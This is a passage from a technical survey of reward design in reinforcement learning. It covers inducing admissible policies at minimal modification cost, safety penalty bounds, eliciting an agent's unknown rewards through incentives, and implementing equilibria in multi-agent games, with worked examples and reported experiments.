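Any solution to the surrogate also satisfies the original constraint, but it may cost more because one admissible policy has to beat the other admissible policies too. Suppose two permitted actions in a single state each have a reward of 5 and the forbidden action has a reward of 0. With a margin of 1, the original problem requires no change. The surrogate requires one permitted action to beat the other by 1, and the smallest change that achieves this moves their rewards to 5.5 and 4.5, at a cost of about 0.71.

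The surrogate's best solution is never worse than the original optimum by more than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive occupancy that any deterministic policy gives any state. To prove this, Banihashem and colleagues start from the best solution to the original problem and take the agent's best policy under it. In each state this policy visits, they lower the reward of every other action by $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$. The chosen policy loses nothing. Any policy that departs from it does so in at least one state with an occupancy of at least $\mu_{\min}$, so it loses at least ε. At most |S||A| rewards change, which gives the square root.

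The error shrinks to zero as the margin does, but it can be large for ordinary values. With a margin of 0.1, a minimum occupancy of 0.01 and 100 state–action pairs, the upper limit on the error is 100, which would exceed every reward in the experiments described below.

The surrogate is just as hard in the worst case, but once the designer has fixed π, only the familiar task of inducing a named policy remains. Rakhsha and colleagues' method does not apply directly, because it assumes that every policy visits every state, and an admissible policy often works by avoiding some of them. Banihashem and colleagues use a convex program that imposes Q-value margins only in the states the target policy visits. The margin for each rival action in such a state is ε divided by the lowest occupancy the state can have when the agent takes that action there and follows the target in every other state the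 target visits. The resulting rewards always satisfy the score margin, and their cost exceeds the minimum by at most the Euclidean norm of these Q-value margins.

### An exact answer when actions do not affect the next state

In some problems, the agent's actions earn rewards but don't affect which state comes next. This is roughly true of an advertising system that picks an advert for each randomly arriving visitor. The designer can then treat each state separately, and the hardness result no longer applies.

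In every state, the designer should favour the permitted action with the highest original reward. This choice gives the best score and is also the cheapest to induce, so the answer does not depend on λ. Let $a^*$ be that action and $\mu(s)$ the occupancy of the state, which is now the same for all policies. The designer finds the threshold $x_s$ that solves

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\bigl[R(s,a)-x_s\bigr]_+ = x_s-R(s,a^*)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)},$$

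then lowers every other reward above $x_s$ to $x_s$ and sets the reward of $a^*$ to $x_s+\varepsilon/\mu(s)$. The left side is the total reduction and the right side is the increase for $a^*$, so the two are always equal. States that the agent never visits need no change.

In the one-state example, the forbidden action has a reward of 5, the permitted actions have rewards of 4 and 1, and the margin is 1. The agent is always in the same state, so that state's occupancy is 1. A threshold of 4 solves the equation, because the forbidden action's reward is 1 above the threshold and the right side is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The forbidden action's reward drops from 5 to 4, and the better permitted action's reward rises from 4 to 5.

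| Change | Forbidden action | Better permitted action | Other permitted action | Euclidean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheapest change | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Punishment alone | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Bonus alone | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheapest change that favours the other permitted action | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.74 |

The last row also shows how the proof works. If the designer swaps the new rewards of the two permitted actions, they become 4 and 3, the margin stays the same, and the cost falls from 3.74 to 2.83. A swap like this never increases the cost, so favouring the permitted action with the higher original reward never has a higher cost than favouring another.

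The best mix of bonus and punishment depends on how many forbidden actions the designer has to deter. If two forbidden actions each had a reward of 5, the cheapest change would lower both rewards by 0.67 and raise the reward of the better permitted action by 1.33, at a cost of 1.63. Punishment alone would cost 2.83, but a bonus alone would still cost 2, because the same bonus works against both forbidden actions.

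### Two ways to estimate the cost

When actions do affect transitions, Banihashem and colleagues have no formula for the solution, but they can bound its value. Φ is the modification cost of the surrogate's best solution plus λ times the score the agent loses under that solution, compared with its best unrestricted policy.

The first pair of limits uses the performance gap $\Delta_\rho$, which is the difference in original score between the best policy of all and the best admissible one:

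$$\Bigl(\lambda+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Bigr)\Delta_\rho\;\le\;\Phi\;\le\;\Bigl(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Bigr)\Delta_\rho+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}.$$

The second uses a gap in Q values. At each state a policy visits, the agent gives up some Q value by taking the policy's action instead of its original favourite. $\Delta_Q$ is the smallest value that an admissible policy can achieve for its largest such loss:

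$$\Bigl(\lambda\mu_{\min}+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Bigr)\Delta_Q\;\le\;\Phi\;\le\;\bigl(\lambda+\sqrt{|S|}\bigr)\Delta_Q+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}.$$

Both gaps equal 1 in the one-state example. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, both pairs of limits put Φ between 1.05 and 3.73. The true value is 2.41, the sum of a cost of 1.41 and a lost score of 1.

The performance gap is more useful when the designer cares mostly about performance. With λ at 100 and a minimum occupancy of 0.1, the two multipliers in the first pair of limits are 100.05 and 110, so the limits differ by only about 10%, apart from the margin term. Inducing the best admissible policy achieves the upper limit, so it is close to the best choice in such cases.

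If the designer cares mostly about keeping the change small, the Q-value gap is usually the better guide. When λ is 0, its lower limit is at least as high as the other measure's, because a policy's loss in score is an average of its Q-value losses and so cannot exceed the largest. Its upper limit can also be much lower. For example, with 25 states and a minimum occupancy of 0.01, its multiplier is 5 instead of 100. But both upper limits include the same margin term, which can be larger than the rest of the limit unless ε is small.

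An algorithm called QGREEDY efficiently computes $\Delta_Q$ and a policy that achieves it. For each state, it finds the smallest loss that a permitted action allows, then records the largest of these losses. The state with the largest loss doesn't matter if the agent can avoid it, so QGREEDY removes that state, every action that might lead to it, and any state left without actions. It repeats these steps until it has to remove a state where the agent might start, and returns the policy from the round with the lowest recorded loss.

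### A local search

The best admissible policy can be expensive to induce, and QGREEDY's policy can perform badly. Banihashem and colleagues' main algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, looks for a compromise:

1. Find the admissible policy with the highest original score, and compute the cost of inducing it with the convex program.
2. List the states that this policy visits, starting with the one where its action loses the most Q value. Those actions are likely to be the most expensive to induce.
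3. In the first state on the list, forbid the policy's current action as well. Find the best policy that remains and compute the cost of inducing it.
4. If the new policy has a lower value of cost minus λ times score, adopt it, keep the extra ban and return to step 2. Otherwise lift the extra ban and try the next state on the list.
5. Stop when no state on the list gives an improvement, and output the rewards that induce the current policy.

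Each adopted policy permanently removes at least one action, so the search must end. It accepts only improvements, so its result is never worse than inducing the best admissible policy. But it can miss a better policy that requires changes in two states if neither change helps on its own. It also never restores a removed action, even if a later change would make that action worthwhile.

### Three small worlds

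Banihashem and colleagues tested the algorithm on three navigation problems, with a discount factor of 0.9, a score margin of 0.1 and a λ of 1. The agent collects a reward when it reaches a goal, then returns to the start. Most other steps give a reward of −1.

In the cliff world, the goal gives a reward of 20, and the designer forbids moves onto the cells at the cliff's edge. In the hacked-action world, three goals give rewards of 50, 10 and 5. The designer forbids the action that leads to the goal with the highest reward because an attacker might hijack it. The agent can take that action only when a move to the right slips and sends it upwards, which happens one time in five. In the grass-and-mud world, two goals each give a reward of 50, and the agent also gets 10 for each action in a grass cell. The designer forbids stepping on the grass to protect it.

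The table gives the surrogate's objective, which is the modification cost minus the score, so lower values are better and negative ones are possible.

| Policy the designer induces | Cliff | Hacked action | Grass and mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy of all (inadmissible) | 0.27 | −2.04 | −9.54 |
| Best admissible policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| QGREEDY's policy | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Local search's policy | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

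The first row is only a reference point, because its policies take forbidden actions. Inducing them still has a cost, since the designer has to create the margin.

In the cliff world, the local search kept its starting policy, a longer route that avoids the edge. QGREEDY's policy moves back and forth between the start and the cell below it. Each wrong step gives up little Q value because the agent could still turn round and head for the goal, but an agent that keeps making the same mistake never reaches the goal. It earns −1 at every step, so its score is −1 and the cost of inducing this policy must be about 2.93.

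The local search helped most in the hacked-action world. Under the best admissible policy, the agent heads for the goal worth 10 and sometimes slips into the position where the forbidden action is available, so the designer has to outweigh that action's reward of 50. The local search instead found a policy that takes the agent to the goal worth 5. The agent earns less, but the designer mainly has to make up the difference between the two goals, and the objective falls from 14.96 to 3.82.

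In the grass-and-mud world, the agent originally prefers a route across the grass. The best admissible policy takes another route to the same goal. The local search instead sends the agent to the other goal, which gives a lower score but requires a smaller change to the rewards. This improves on the best admissible policy by only 1.54.

Banihashem and colleagues also varied the margin from 0 to 1 and λ from 0 to 10, and the local search still did at least as well as the two simpler admissible choices. A larger margin hurt the local search less than it hurt the best admissible policy, probably because the search accounts for the cost of inducing each policy. A larger λ helped the best admissible policy more, as expected, since that policy has the highest score of any admissible policy.

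These results are good evidence that considering cost and performance together can help. They are much weaker evidence of how close the search comes to the optimum, because Banihashem and colleagues do not report the true optimum for any of the three worlds. The largest world described has only 24 states, and in all three the agent plans perfectly from a complete model.

### Problems too large for a table

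The algorithm needs a separate entry for every state and action. Banihashem and colleagues left to future work larger problems in which a neural network or another model must estimate values for states not encountered in training. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends permitted-action sets to linear MDPs, but a single program is enough only if all the candidate policies visit the same states. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) had already studied a related problem in which the optimal policy must belong to a target set. The designer in that problem balances faster learning against rewards sparse enough to interpret, and does not try to stay close to an original reward function.

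Most work with neural networks takes a simpler approach and penalises unsafe behaviour. The question is then how large the penalty must be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap where the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps, and ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on, while a safe agent earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step. Safe actions therefore always have higher Q values if

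$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and $H$ at 10, any $C$ above about 1.87 is enough. The longer an unsafe course of action can earn rewards before it fails, the larger the penalty has to be.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty for tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches a safe or an unsafe final state. An agent that receives less than

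$$\min\Bigl\{r_{\min},\;(r_{\min}-r_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Bigr\}$$

for an unsafe ending will minimise the probability of one, whatever the other rewards are. $D$ is the longest expected time to reach an ending. In this formula $C$ stands for controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic world and approaches 0 as chance takes over. With rewards between −1 and 1, a $D$ of 10 and a $C$ of 0.5, the penalty is −40. It has to cover the worst case, and in one of their own small examples a milder penalty was sometimes enough.

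Calculating $D$ and $C$ exactly would require examining every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. They tested this with neural networks on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot crashed much less often than robots trained with three standard methods, including two designed for safety constraints, but it collected less reward.

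These formulas ensure safety, but they do not minimise the size of the change. They use only penalties, whereas in the one-state example combining a penalty with a bonus reduced the size of the change from 2 to 1.41. A designer who responds to uncertainty by choosing a very large penalty may also slow learning, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues found in a small grid world. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty weights can make training noisier and the agent too cautious. In the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), settings outside the proved bounds led to more violations, while a severe penalty kept violations low but made the agent less efficient.

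Penalties on particular actions in particular states, which come closest to Banihashem and colleagues' forbidden actions, have also worked with neural networks. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) reports case studies in which designers labelled state–action pairs as undesirable and reduced the reward for them. In one, the agent's overall reward went up because the undesirable behaviour had been working against the agent's own goal.

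## What if the designer does not know the agent's own rewards?

Parents, teachers and retailers rarely know how much a child, a student or a customer values each outcome. Zhang and Parkes argue against asking the agent directly. People find it hard to put a number on a single state when its worth depends on what follows, or to compare policies they have never considered. Questions are also intrusive, and a designer who cannot give the agent orders cannot make it answer. Zhang and Parkes instead have the designer change the incentives and learn from how the agent responds.

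### Why watching alone is not enough

Suppose a teacher wants a student to check every homework answer and to read ahead for the next lesson, but the student does neither. The student measures the effort of each task in gold stars, and will do a task only if it earns more stars than the effort is worth. The student's behaviour shows that they enjoy neither task, but it would be the same whether each task took 1 star's worth of effort or 100. A reward of two stars per task would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

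The same is true of any agent that maximises reward. Multiplying all its rewards by 100 leaves its best policy unchanged, but makes the reward changes needed to alter that policy 100 times larger. A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any policy, because the agent would then be indifferent between them.

### Guess, offer and observe

Zhang and Parkes call their method active indirect elicitation. It has four steps:

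1. The designer guesses a reward function that fits all the agent's behaviour so far. For this guess, some admissible incentive must induce the target policy with the required margin.
2. The designer offers that incentive.
3. If the agent adopts the target policy, the search ends, even if the guess was wrong.
4. If the agent adopts some other policy π′, the guess was certainly wrong. The designer notes that π′ is optimal for the agent's true rewards $R$ plus the payments $\hat\Delta$, and returns to step 1.

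The note in step 4 is Ng and Russell's optimality condition, with π′ as the policy and $R+\hat\Delta$ as the rewards. Only $R$ is unknown, so the condition gives linear constraints on $R$, and a linear program can find the next guess. If no guess satisfies all the constraints, no admissible incentive can induce the target with that margin.

In the homework example, suppose the true costs are 6 stars for checking and 3 for reading, and the teacher can spend at most 10 stars per homework. The required margin is small enough to ignore. A scheme can work only if the costs total less than 10, so the teacher considers only pairs of costs in the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). In each round the teacher guesses the pair at the centroid, or balance point, of the remaining region and divides any spare stars equally between the tasks.

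| Round | Guessed costs (checking, reading) | Stars offered | Student's response | What the teacher learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33, 3.33 | 5, 5 | Reads only | Checking costs at least 5, reading at most 5 |
| 2 | 6.67, 1.67 | 7.5, 2.5 | Checks only | Checking costs at most 7.5, reading at least 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.83, 3.33 | 6.25, 3.75 | Does both | The scheme works |

The two failed rounds shrink the triangle's area from 50 to 12.5 and then to 3.125. The third guess is still slightly wrong, but close enough for the offer to work.

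A student with costs of 7 and 4 would respond the same way in rounds 1 and 2, then refuse both tasks in round 3. The teacher could then infer that the costs are at least 6.25 and 3.75, which add up to 10. With any margin, no guess would remain, and the teacher would know that 10 stars are too few.

The successful scheme costs 10 stars, although slightly more than 9 would have been enough. When the rewards are unknown, Zhang and Parkes accept any admissible incentive that works rather than minimising cost. They also ignore what the designer spends on failed rounds, which here is 5 stars and then 7.5. *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) instead minimises the designer's total expected cost, and doing so may not require full knowledge of the agent's rewards. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) assumes that the agent's reward function is on a finite list. The designer looks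 for a sequence of incentives that, whichever function is true, gives the agent the best chance of reaching a target state, at the lowest worst-case expected cost.

### Why the search ends

A failed offer rules out more than the guess behind it, because the offer included a margin. If every state's reward is within δ of the guess, each state's value is within δ/(1 − γ) of its predicted value. The difference in Q value between two actions then shifts by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). With a Q-value margin of ε, the target policy therefore stays optimal as long as no reward is off by as much as

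$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}.$$

If the agent rejects the target, at least one of its rewards must differ from the guess by δ or more. We can divide the space of possible reward functions into boxes with sides of length δ. No box can contain two failed guesses, so the number of boxes limits the number of rounds. If each reward lies in a range of width $W$, there are about $(W/\delta)^{|S|}$ boxes.

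This proves that the search ends no matter how the designer chooses among the possible guesses, but the limit is far too high to be useful. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 0.1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is about 4 × 10²⁵ rounds.

Guessing the centroid gives a much better limit. The region of remaining reward functions is convex, and after a failed guess the new constraints exclude the centroid. A flat boundary through the centroid can therefore separate off a part of the region that contains no possible reward function. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any such part has at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. Each failure thus leaves at most 63% of the region, and Zhang and Parkes limit the number of rounds to

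$$|S|\,\log_b\frac{W}{\delta}, \qquad b=\frac{1}{1-1/e}\approx 1.58.$$

In the ten-state case, the limit drops to about 128 rounds. Each failure in the homework example removed three quarters of the triangle, which is more than the theorem guarantees.

Finding the exact centroid is computationally hard in many dimensions, but the designer can instead guess the average of a modest number of random points from the region. The logarithmic limit then holds with a probability as high as the designer wants. The time to compute each guess grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the states makes it take about 64 times as long. Zhang and Parkes doubted that this would be practical for large problems.

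### A faster way to choose the guess

The practical alternative is a linear program that chooses the guess and the payments together. A constraint's slack is the amount by which the guess satisfies it. The program maximizes the smallest slack across the constraints from the agent's original policy, each later response and the target policy. Slack in the constraints from the agent's observed policies keeps the guess away from the edges of the remaining region. Slack in the target's constraints gives the offer a wide safety margin, so that a failure rules out a large volume around the guess. A small penalty on the size of the guessed rewards prevents the program from creating slack by making all the numbers bigger.

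In the first round of the homework example, ignoring the penalty, this program guesses a cost of 2.5 for each task and offers 5 stars for each. Each guessed cost is then 2.5 above zero and 2.5 below the payment. The offers in the next two rounds also match those in the table, although the program never computes a centroid.

Zhang and Parkes tested the method on a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wants a publisher to arrange a website's links in a particular way. The search took about 10 rounds on average for MDPs with up to 100 states. They report this average only in a footnote, without the spread or the worst case. The heuristic itself has no logarithmic guarantee. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang and colleagues developed the advertising tests further and extended the method to designers who see only part of the agent's policy or care about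 only part of it.

### When the designer has no named target

Zhang and Parkes also used elicitation to look for the best policy a designer can afford. The designer must keep searching even after the agent does what was predicted, because the agent's true rewards might allow something better. The designer tracks the best result so far and considers only guesses about those rewards under which some incentive would improve on it by at least a small amount κ. Each round either rules out a guess or improves the best result. When no such guess is left, the best result found is within κ of the best that any admissible incentive could achieve with the required margin.

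The experiments used the example of the child who walks home from school past a park. Across grids of 6 to 16 states, choosing guesses and payments with large slack took fewer than 7 rounds on average, including the rounds needed to prove that nothing better was possible. All four rules for choosing guesses averaged under 15 rounds on the larger grids. If rewards can lie anywhere between −4 and 4, the box-counting limit for 16 states is about 10⁵⁷ rounds. However, each average comes from only 10 random problems. The designer also has to solve at least one mixed integer program per round. The computation already took minutes with 20 states, so it is likely to become a problem before the number of rounds does.

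*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* extends the method beyond payments and MDPs. Zhang and colleagues model the agent as a known function that takes an environment and hidden parameters, such as a web user's tastes, and returns a decision. A goal function assigns a value to each combination of a decision and a change to the environment.

The designer then runs a binary search over that value. It sets a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values still in question, and tries changes that would reach the threshold under some parameters consistent with past behaviour. If the agent's response reaches the threshold, the designer raises it. If no consistent parameters remain, the designer lowers it. With $|I|$ possible parameter settings, goal values between $G_l$ and $G_u$ and a tolerance of κ, the search takes at most

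$$\left\lceil \log_2\left\lceil\frac{G_u-G_l}{\kappa}\right\rceil\right\rceil + |I|$$

rounds. If the goal ranges from 0 to 100, the tolerance is 1 and there are 50 possible settings, the limit is 57.

When the parameters can vary continuously, a box-counting argument again shows that the search ends. A logarithmic limit requires the set of remaining parameters to stay convex, which it does when the agent solves a linear program with unknown costs and the designer wants one specific decision. The faster search also has a weaker guarantee, because it is certain to find a suitable change only if one exists with twice the required robustness to errors in the parameters.

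Zhang and Parkes had already noted that the same learning step applies when the designer changes transitions, because the designer can write the optimality constraints for the environment the agent has just faced. Finding an environment that would induce the target policy may be much harder, since that problem is no longer a linear program.

### What the method assumes about the agent

Elicitation requires the agent to plan optimally, add payments to its own rewards at face value, and keep the same preferences throughout. The designer must also know the transition probabilities and see the agent's whole policy. But if the designer sees only the agent's path through the states, it can estimate the constraints from samples.

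Zhang and Parkes expect mild violations of the assumptions to do little harm, but the method never discards a constraint. In the first round of the homework example, the teacher learns that checking costs at least 5 stars and reading at most 5. Suppose the costs then change to 4 for checking and 5.5 for reading. Offers of 4.25 and 5.75 would now work, but the old constraints permanently exclude the true costs. The teacher never offers more than 5 stars for reading and eventually concludes that no scheme works. One mistake by the student could have the same effect. As future work, Zhang and Parkes suggested a Bayesian version that would treat each response as evidence about the rewards.

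The agent must also be myopic. A strategic student might refuse a fair offer in the hope of a better one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently patient agent will still adopt the target. A misleading response may improve the next offer, but it also rules out possible reward functions, and the designer stops offering rewards when none of those functions is left. In the homework example, the final scheme leaves the student 1 star better off on every homework, while the student gains nothing if the teacher gives up. A student who cares enough about future homework will therefore accept the target before the offers stop.

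This argument applies when the designer cares only about whether the agent adopts the target policy, and the agent prefers any of the designer's changes to none. The agent can still prolong the search and collect incentives along the way, which matters if the designer also wants to limit its costs. The argument also doesn't apply to the search for the best policy within the designer's budget, where Zhang and Parkes left strategic agents to future work. A designer can weaken the agent's motive to mislead by waiting before it acts on what it has observed, because an agent that discounts the future then gains less from a better offer.

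### Estimating rewards for a gradient method

Hypergradient methods, which follow the slope of the designer's objective while accounting for how the agent responds, usually need the agent's reward function. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In its setting, the designer sees only the agent's trajectories, which are the states it visits and the actions it takes. The designer influences the agent through the transitions, either by setting features of the environment or by acting in it alongside the agent.

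The agent is entropy-regularised, so its behaviour reveals the strength of its preferences as well as their order. If τ is the weight on entropy, an agent that takes the better of two actions 88% of the time has Q values 2τ apart, and one that takes it 99.3% of the time has Q values 5τ apart. The behaviour of an agent that always takes its best action doesn't reveal the strength of its preferences in this way, so Zhang and Parkes have to vary the payments.

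Inverse reinforcement learning also cannot distinguish the agent's true rewards from a version altered by potential-based shaping using trajectories from one environment, because shaping changes the rewards but not the behaviour. This is harmless if the designer only adds payments, since with fixed transitions both versions lead to the same choices under any payments, but it can mislead a designer who changes the transitions. Suppose the designer can make an action lead more often to room X and less often to room Y, and the agent values X at 3 and Y at 1. The change makes the action more attractive. But if the estimated rewards were shaped by a potential of 4 in X and 0 in Y, the estimated values would be −1 and 1, and the designer would expect the change to make the action less attractive.

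Kusaka and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by combining estimates from different environments, which the designer gets anyway because each of its updates changes the transitions. They assume that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The true weights $\omega^*$ stay the same throughout, but behaviour in environment $k$ reveals only some combinations of them. A matrix $C_k$ describes which ones, and the estimate $\omega_k$ from that environment satisfies $C_k(\omega_k-\omega^*)=0$. The designer then solves

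$$\Bigl(\sum_k C_k\Bigr)\,\omega = \sum_k C_k\,\omega_k.$$

If behaviour in one environment shows that two weights add up to 5, and behaviour in another shows that they differ by 1, the weights must be 3 and 2. Kusaka and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied environments determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward, which does not affect the hypergradient. With limited data, noise can make it look as if the behaviour reveals a combination of weights when it does not, so their algorithm discards combinations with a weak signal.

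In each round, the agent learns its best response and the designer records the agent's trajectories. The designer then updates its estimate of the agent's rewards and simulates an agent with the estimated rewards to compute the next step. Kusaka and colleagues compared this method with an "oracle" that knows the true rewards and transitions.

In a three-state game, the designer could force the agent into a loop the designer liked, but the agent would then learn to avoid the loop, and the designer would get no reward. Both the new method and the oracle learnt not to force it. A version that ignored the agent's response kept forcing the loop and lost its reward. In a continuous control task, where the agent tried to stay at one point and the designer tried to make it oscillate around another, the new method performed about as well as the oracle. Each result comes from three training runs.

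The third task was a building with eight zones. The designer set the insulation and airflow, and the agent managed the heating and cooling with only four controls. A version that estimated the rewards once, at the start, recovered rewards that were far too steep. Its gradients reached a magnitude of about 10 million, compared with about 10 for the full method, and it performed much worse. The full method beat the oracle over five runs. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to smoother estimated rewards, which helped the search avoid a poor local optimum where the oracle got stuck. The result is therefore not evidence that the estimated gradient was more accurate than the true one.

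The theory assumes that the agent responds optimally and that the designer knows which features matter to it. The designer also needs a model or simulator of the environment. When estimates are noisy, the main convergence result assumes that the sequence of environments is fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses each environment based on earlier results. Kusaka and colleagues prove a version of the result for environments chosen this way, but it applies to a slightly modified algorithm.

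The method also requires more from the agent than elicitation does. The agent has to learn a new best response after each update the designer makes, and one check of the method's numerical stability used 400 updates. That is feasible with a simulated agent, but a teacher could hardly change a student's incentives 400 times and wait for the student to adapt each time.

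## What changes when several agents respond to the rewards?

With several agents, the best policy for one can depend on what the others do. The target becomes a joint policy, consisting of one policy for each agent, and the designer has to predict how the agents will respond to one another as well as to the rewards. Wei and colleagues' designer did not face this difficulty because none of the agents it rewarded affected another.

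The usual prediction is that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own part. But a game can have several equilibria, and the agents may settle on the wrong one, so the designer can try to make the target policy the only equilibrium. A stronger aim is to make each agent's part dominant, meaning that no alternative is better for that agent whatever the others do, so the agent does not need to predict their behavior.

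### Promises that never fall due

Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. Sharing a provider halves its speed. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

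Both outcomes in which the agents use different providers are equilibria, but each agent prefers the one where it uses the fast provider. If both choose the fast provider, each gets only 3.

Suppose the designer wants agent 1 to use the fast provider and agent 2 the slow one. The designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. With these promises, agent 1 gets 13 from choosing fast and 4 from choosing slow if agent 2 chooses fast, and 6 and 2 respectively if agent 2 chooses slow. Agent 2 gets 4 from choosing slow and 3 from choosing fast if agent 1 chooses fast, and 12 and 6 respectively if agent 1 chooses slow. Fast is therefore the dominant choice for agent 1, and slow for agent 2. When they make these choices, neither promise applies, so the designer pays nothing.

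Monderer and Tennenholtz call this k-implementation, where k is the most the designer may actually have to pay. They assume only that agents avoid dominated choices. For a single target $z$, the lowest possible k is

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\bigl[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\bigr].$$

$U_i$ is agent $i$'s original payoff, $z_i$ is its part of the target and $z_{-i}$ is everyone else's. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by departing from the target while the others comply, and the designer has to compensate the agent for that gain. Promises for other outcomes cost nothing because those outcomes do not occur. The cost is therefore zero exactly when the target is already an equilibrium. Getting both agents to use the fast provider would cost 2, since each could gain 1 by switching, and getting both to use the slow one would cost 8.

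The same approach works for random targets if the designer can send private recommendations. In the example, the designer could toss a coin to decide which agent to send to the fast provider, so that each gets 5 on average. It would promise each agent a large payment for following its recommendation when the other agent does not. Following the recommendation is then a dominant strategy, and because both agents follow, the designer again pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this works for every mixed-strategy equilibrium, where agents choose at random, and for every correlated equilibrium, where a mediator coordinates their choices as the coin does here.

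### What the promises require

The agents must believe that the designer would pay, and the designer must be able to see what they did. The promised payments must also be as large as the agents' payoffs require, even if the designer never expects to make them.

Large promises can backfire if the agents collude. With promises of 10, two agents who both use the fast provider receive 16 between them, compared with 10 at the target, so agent 1 could bribe agent 2 to use it too. Promises just above 1 and 4 would have been enough to make the target dominant, and colluding agents would have received only about 7 or 8 in total. Monderer and Tennenholtz also warn that a system failure could trigger a payment that the designer never meant to make.

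A designer may have to pay agents that are still learning. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers a mediator who knows only that each agent's regret, its total shortfall against the best fixed strategy, grows more slowly than time. A mediator with a fixed total budget cannot guarantee that such agents will reach the chosen equilibrium, probably because they can keep drifting away until the mediator runs out of money to bring them back.

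Private information can make an equilibrium impossible to induce, however large the bonuses. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, an agent has to choose U in one situation, where D would earn it 7 more, and D in another, where U would earn it 1 more. The designer sees the agent's action but not its situation, so the same bonuses apply in both. The bonus for U would have to exceed the bonus for D by at least 7, and the bonus for D would have to exceed the bonus for U by at least 1, which is impossible.

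As with a single agent, the problem becomes harder when the designer would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given k is enough to keep the agents within a chosen set of outcomes, even with two agents.

### A unique equilibrium in a Markov game

A Markov game extends an MDP to several agents, so rewards and transitions depend on everyone's actions. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) covers two-agent games with a fixed number of steps, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The designer makes the smallest change to the payoffs that makes a chosen joint policy the only equilibrium in every state and at every step. The designer can also require the game's value, which is agent 1's expected total payoff at equilibrium, to fall within a chosen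 range.

With several agents, the target policy may be random. A random policy can never be a single agent's only optimal policy, but it can be part of a game's only equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit an agent that plays rock more than a third of the time.

Wu and colleagues prove that the target is the only equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold in every state and at every step:

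- Against the other agent's target policy, all the actions an agent's own target policy uses have the same expected payoff.
- Any action that the target policy never uses is strictly worse for that agent.
- The following matrix is invertible, where $R_{\text{used}}$ contains agent 1's payoffs for the actions in use:

$$\begin{bmatrix} R_{\text{used}} & -\mathbf{1}\\ \mathbf{1}^{\top} & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

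In a game with several steps, these payoffs are Q values, which include what the agents can expect later.

The matrix condition excludes games such as the one where every payoff is zero. If the target uses every action, that game meets the other two conditions, but every other joint policy is also an equilibrium. More generally, if the matrix is not invertible, one agent can shift its probabilities slightly without giving the other a reason to respond, which produces a second equilibrium.

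Only a square matrix can be invertible, so both agents must use the same number of actions in each state. If the numbers match, a suitable game exists as long as the designer's range includes a value strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $b$ is the largest payoff allowed.

As in the single-agent convex program, fixing the target turns the agents' optimisation into linear constraints on payoffs and state values, except for the matrix condition, which is not convex. Wu and colleagues' algorithm first ignores this condition and solves the remaining convex program, with a small margin for unused actions. It then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game that has value zero and the target as its only equilibrium. The sum satisfies the matrix condition with probability 1, and the cost approaches the minimum as the margins shrink.

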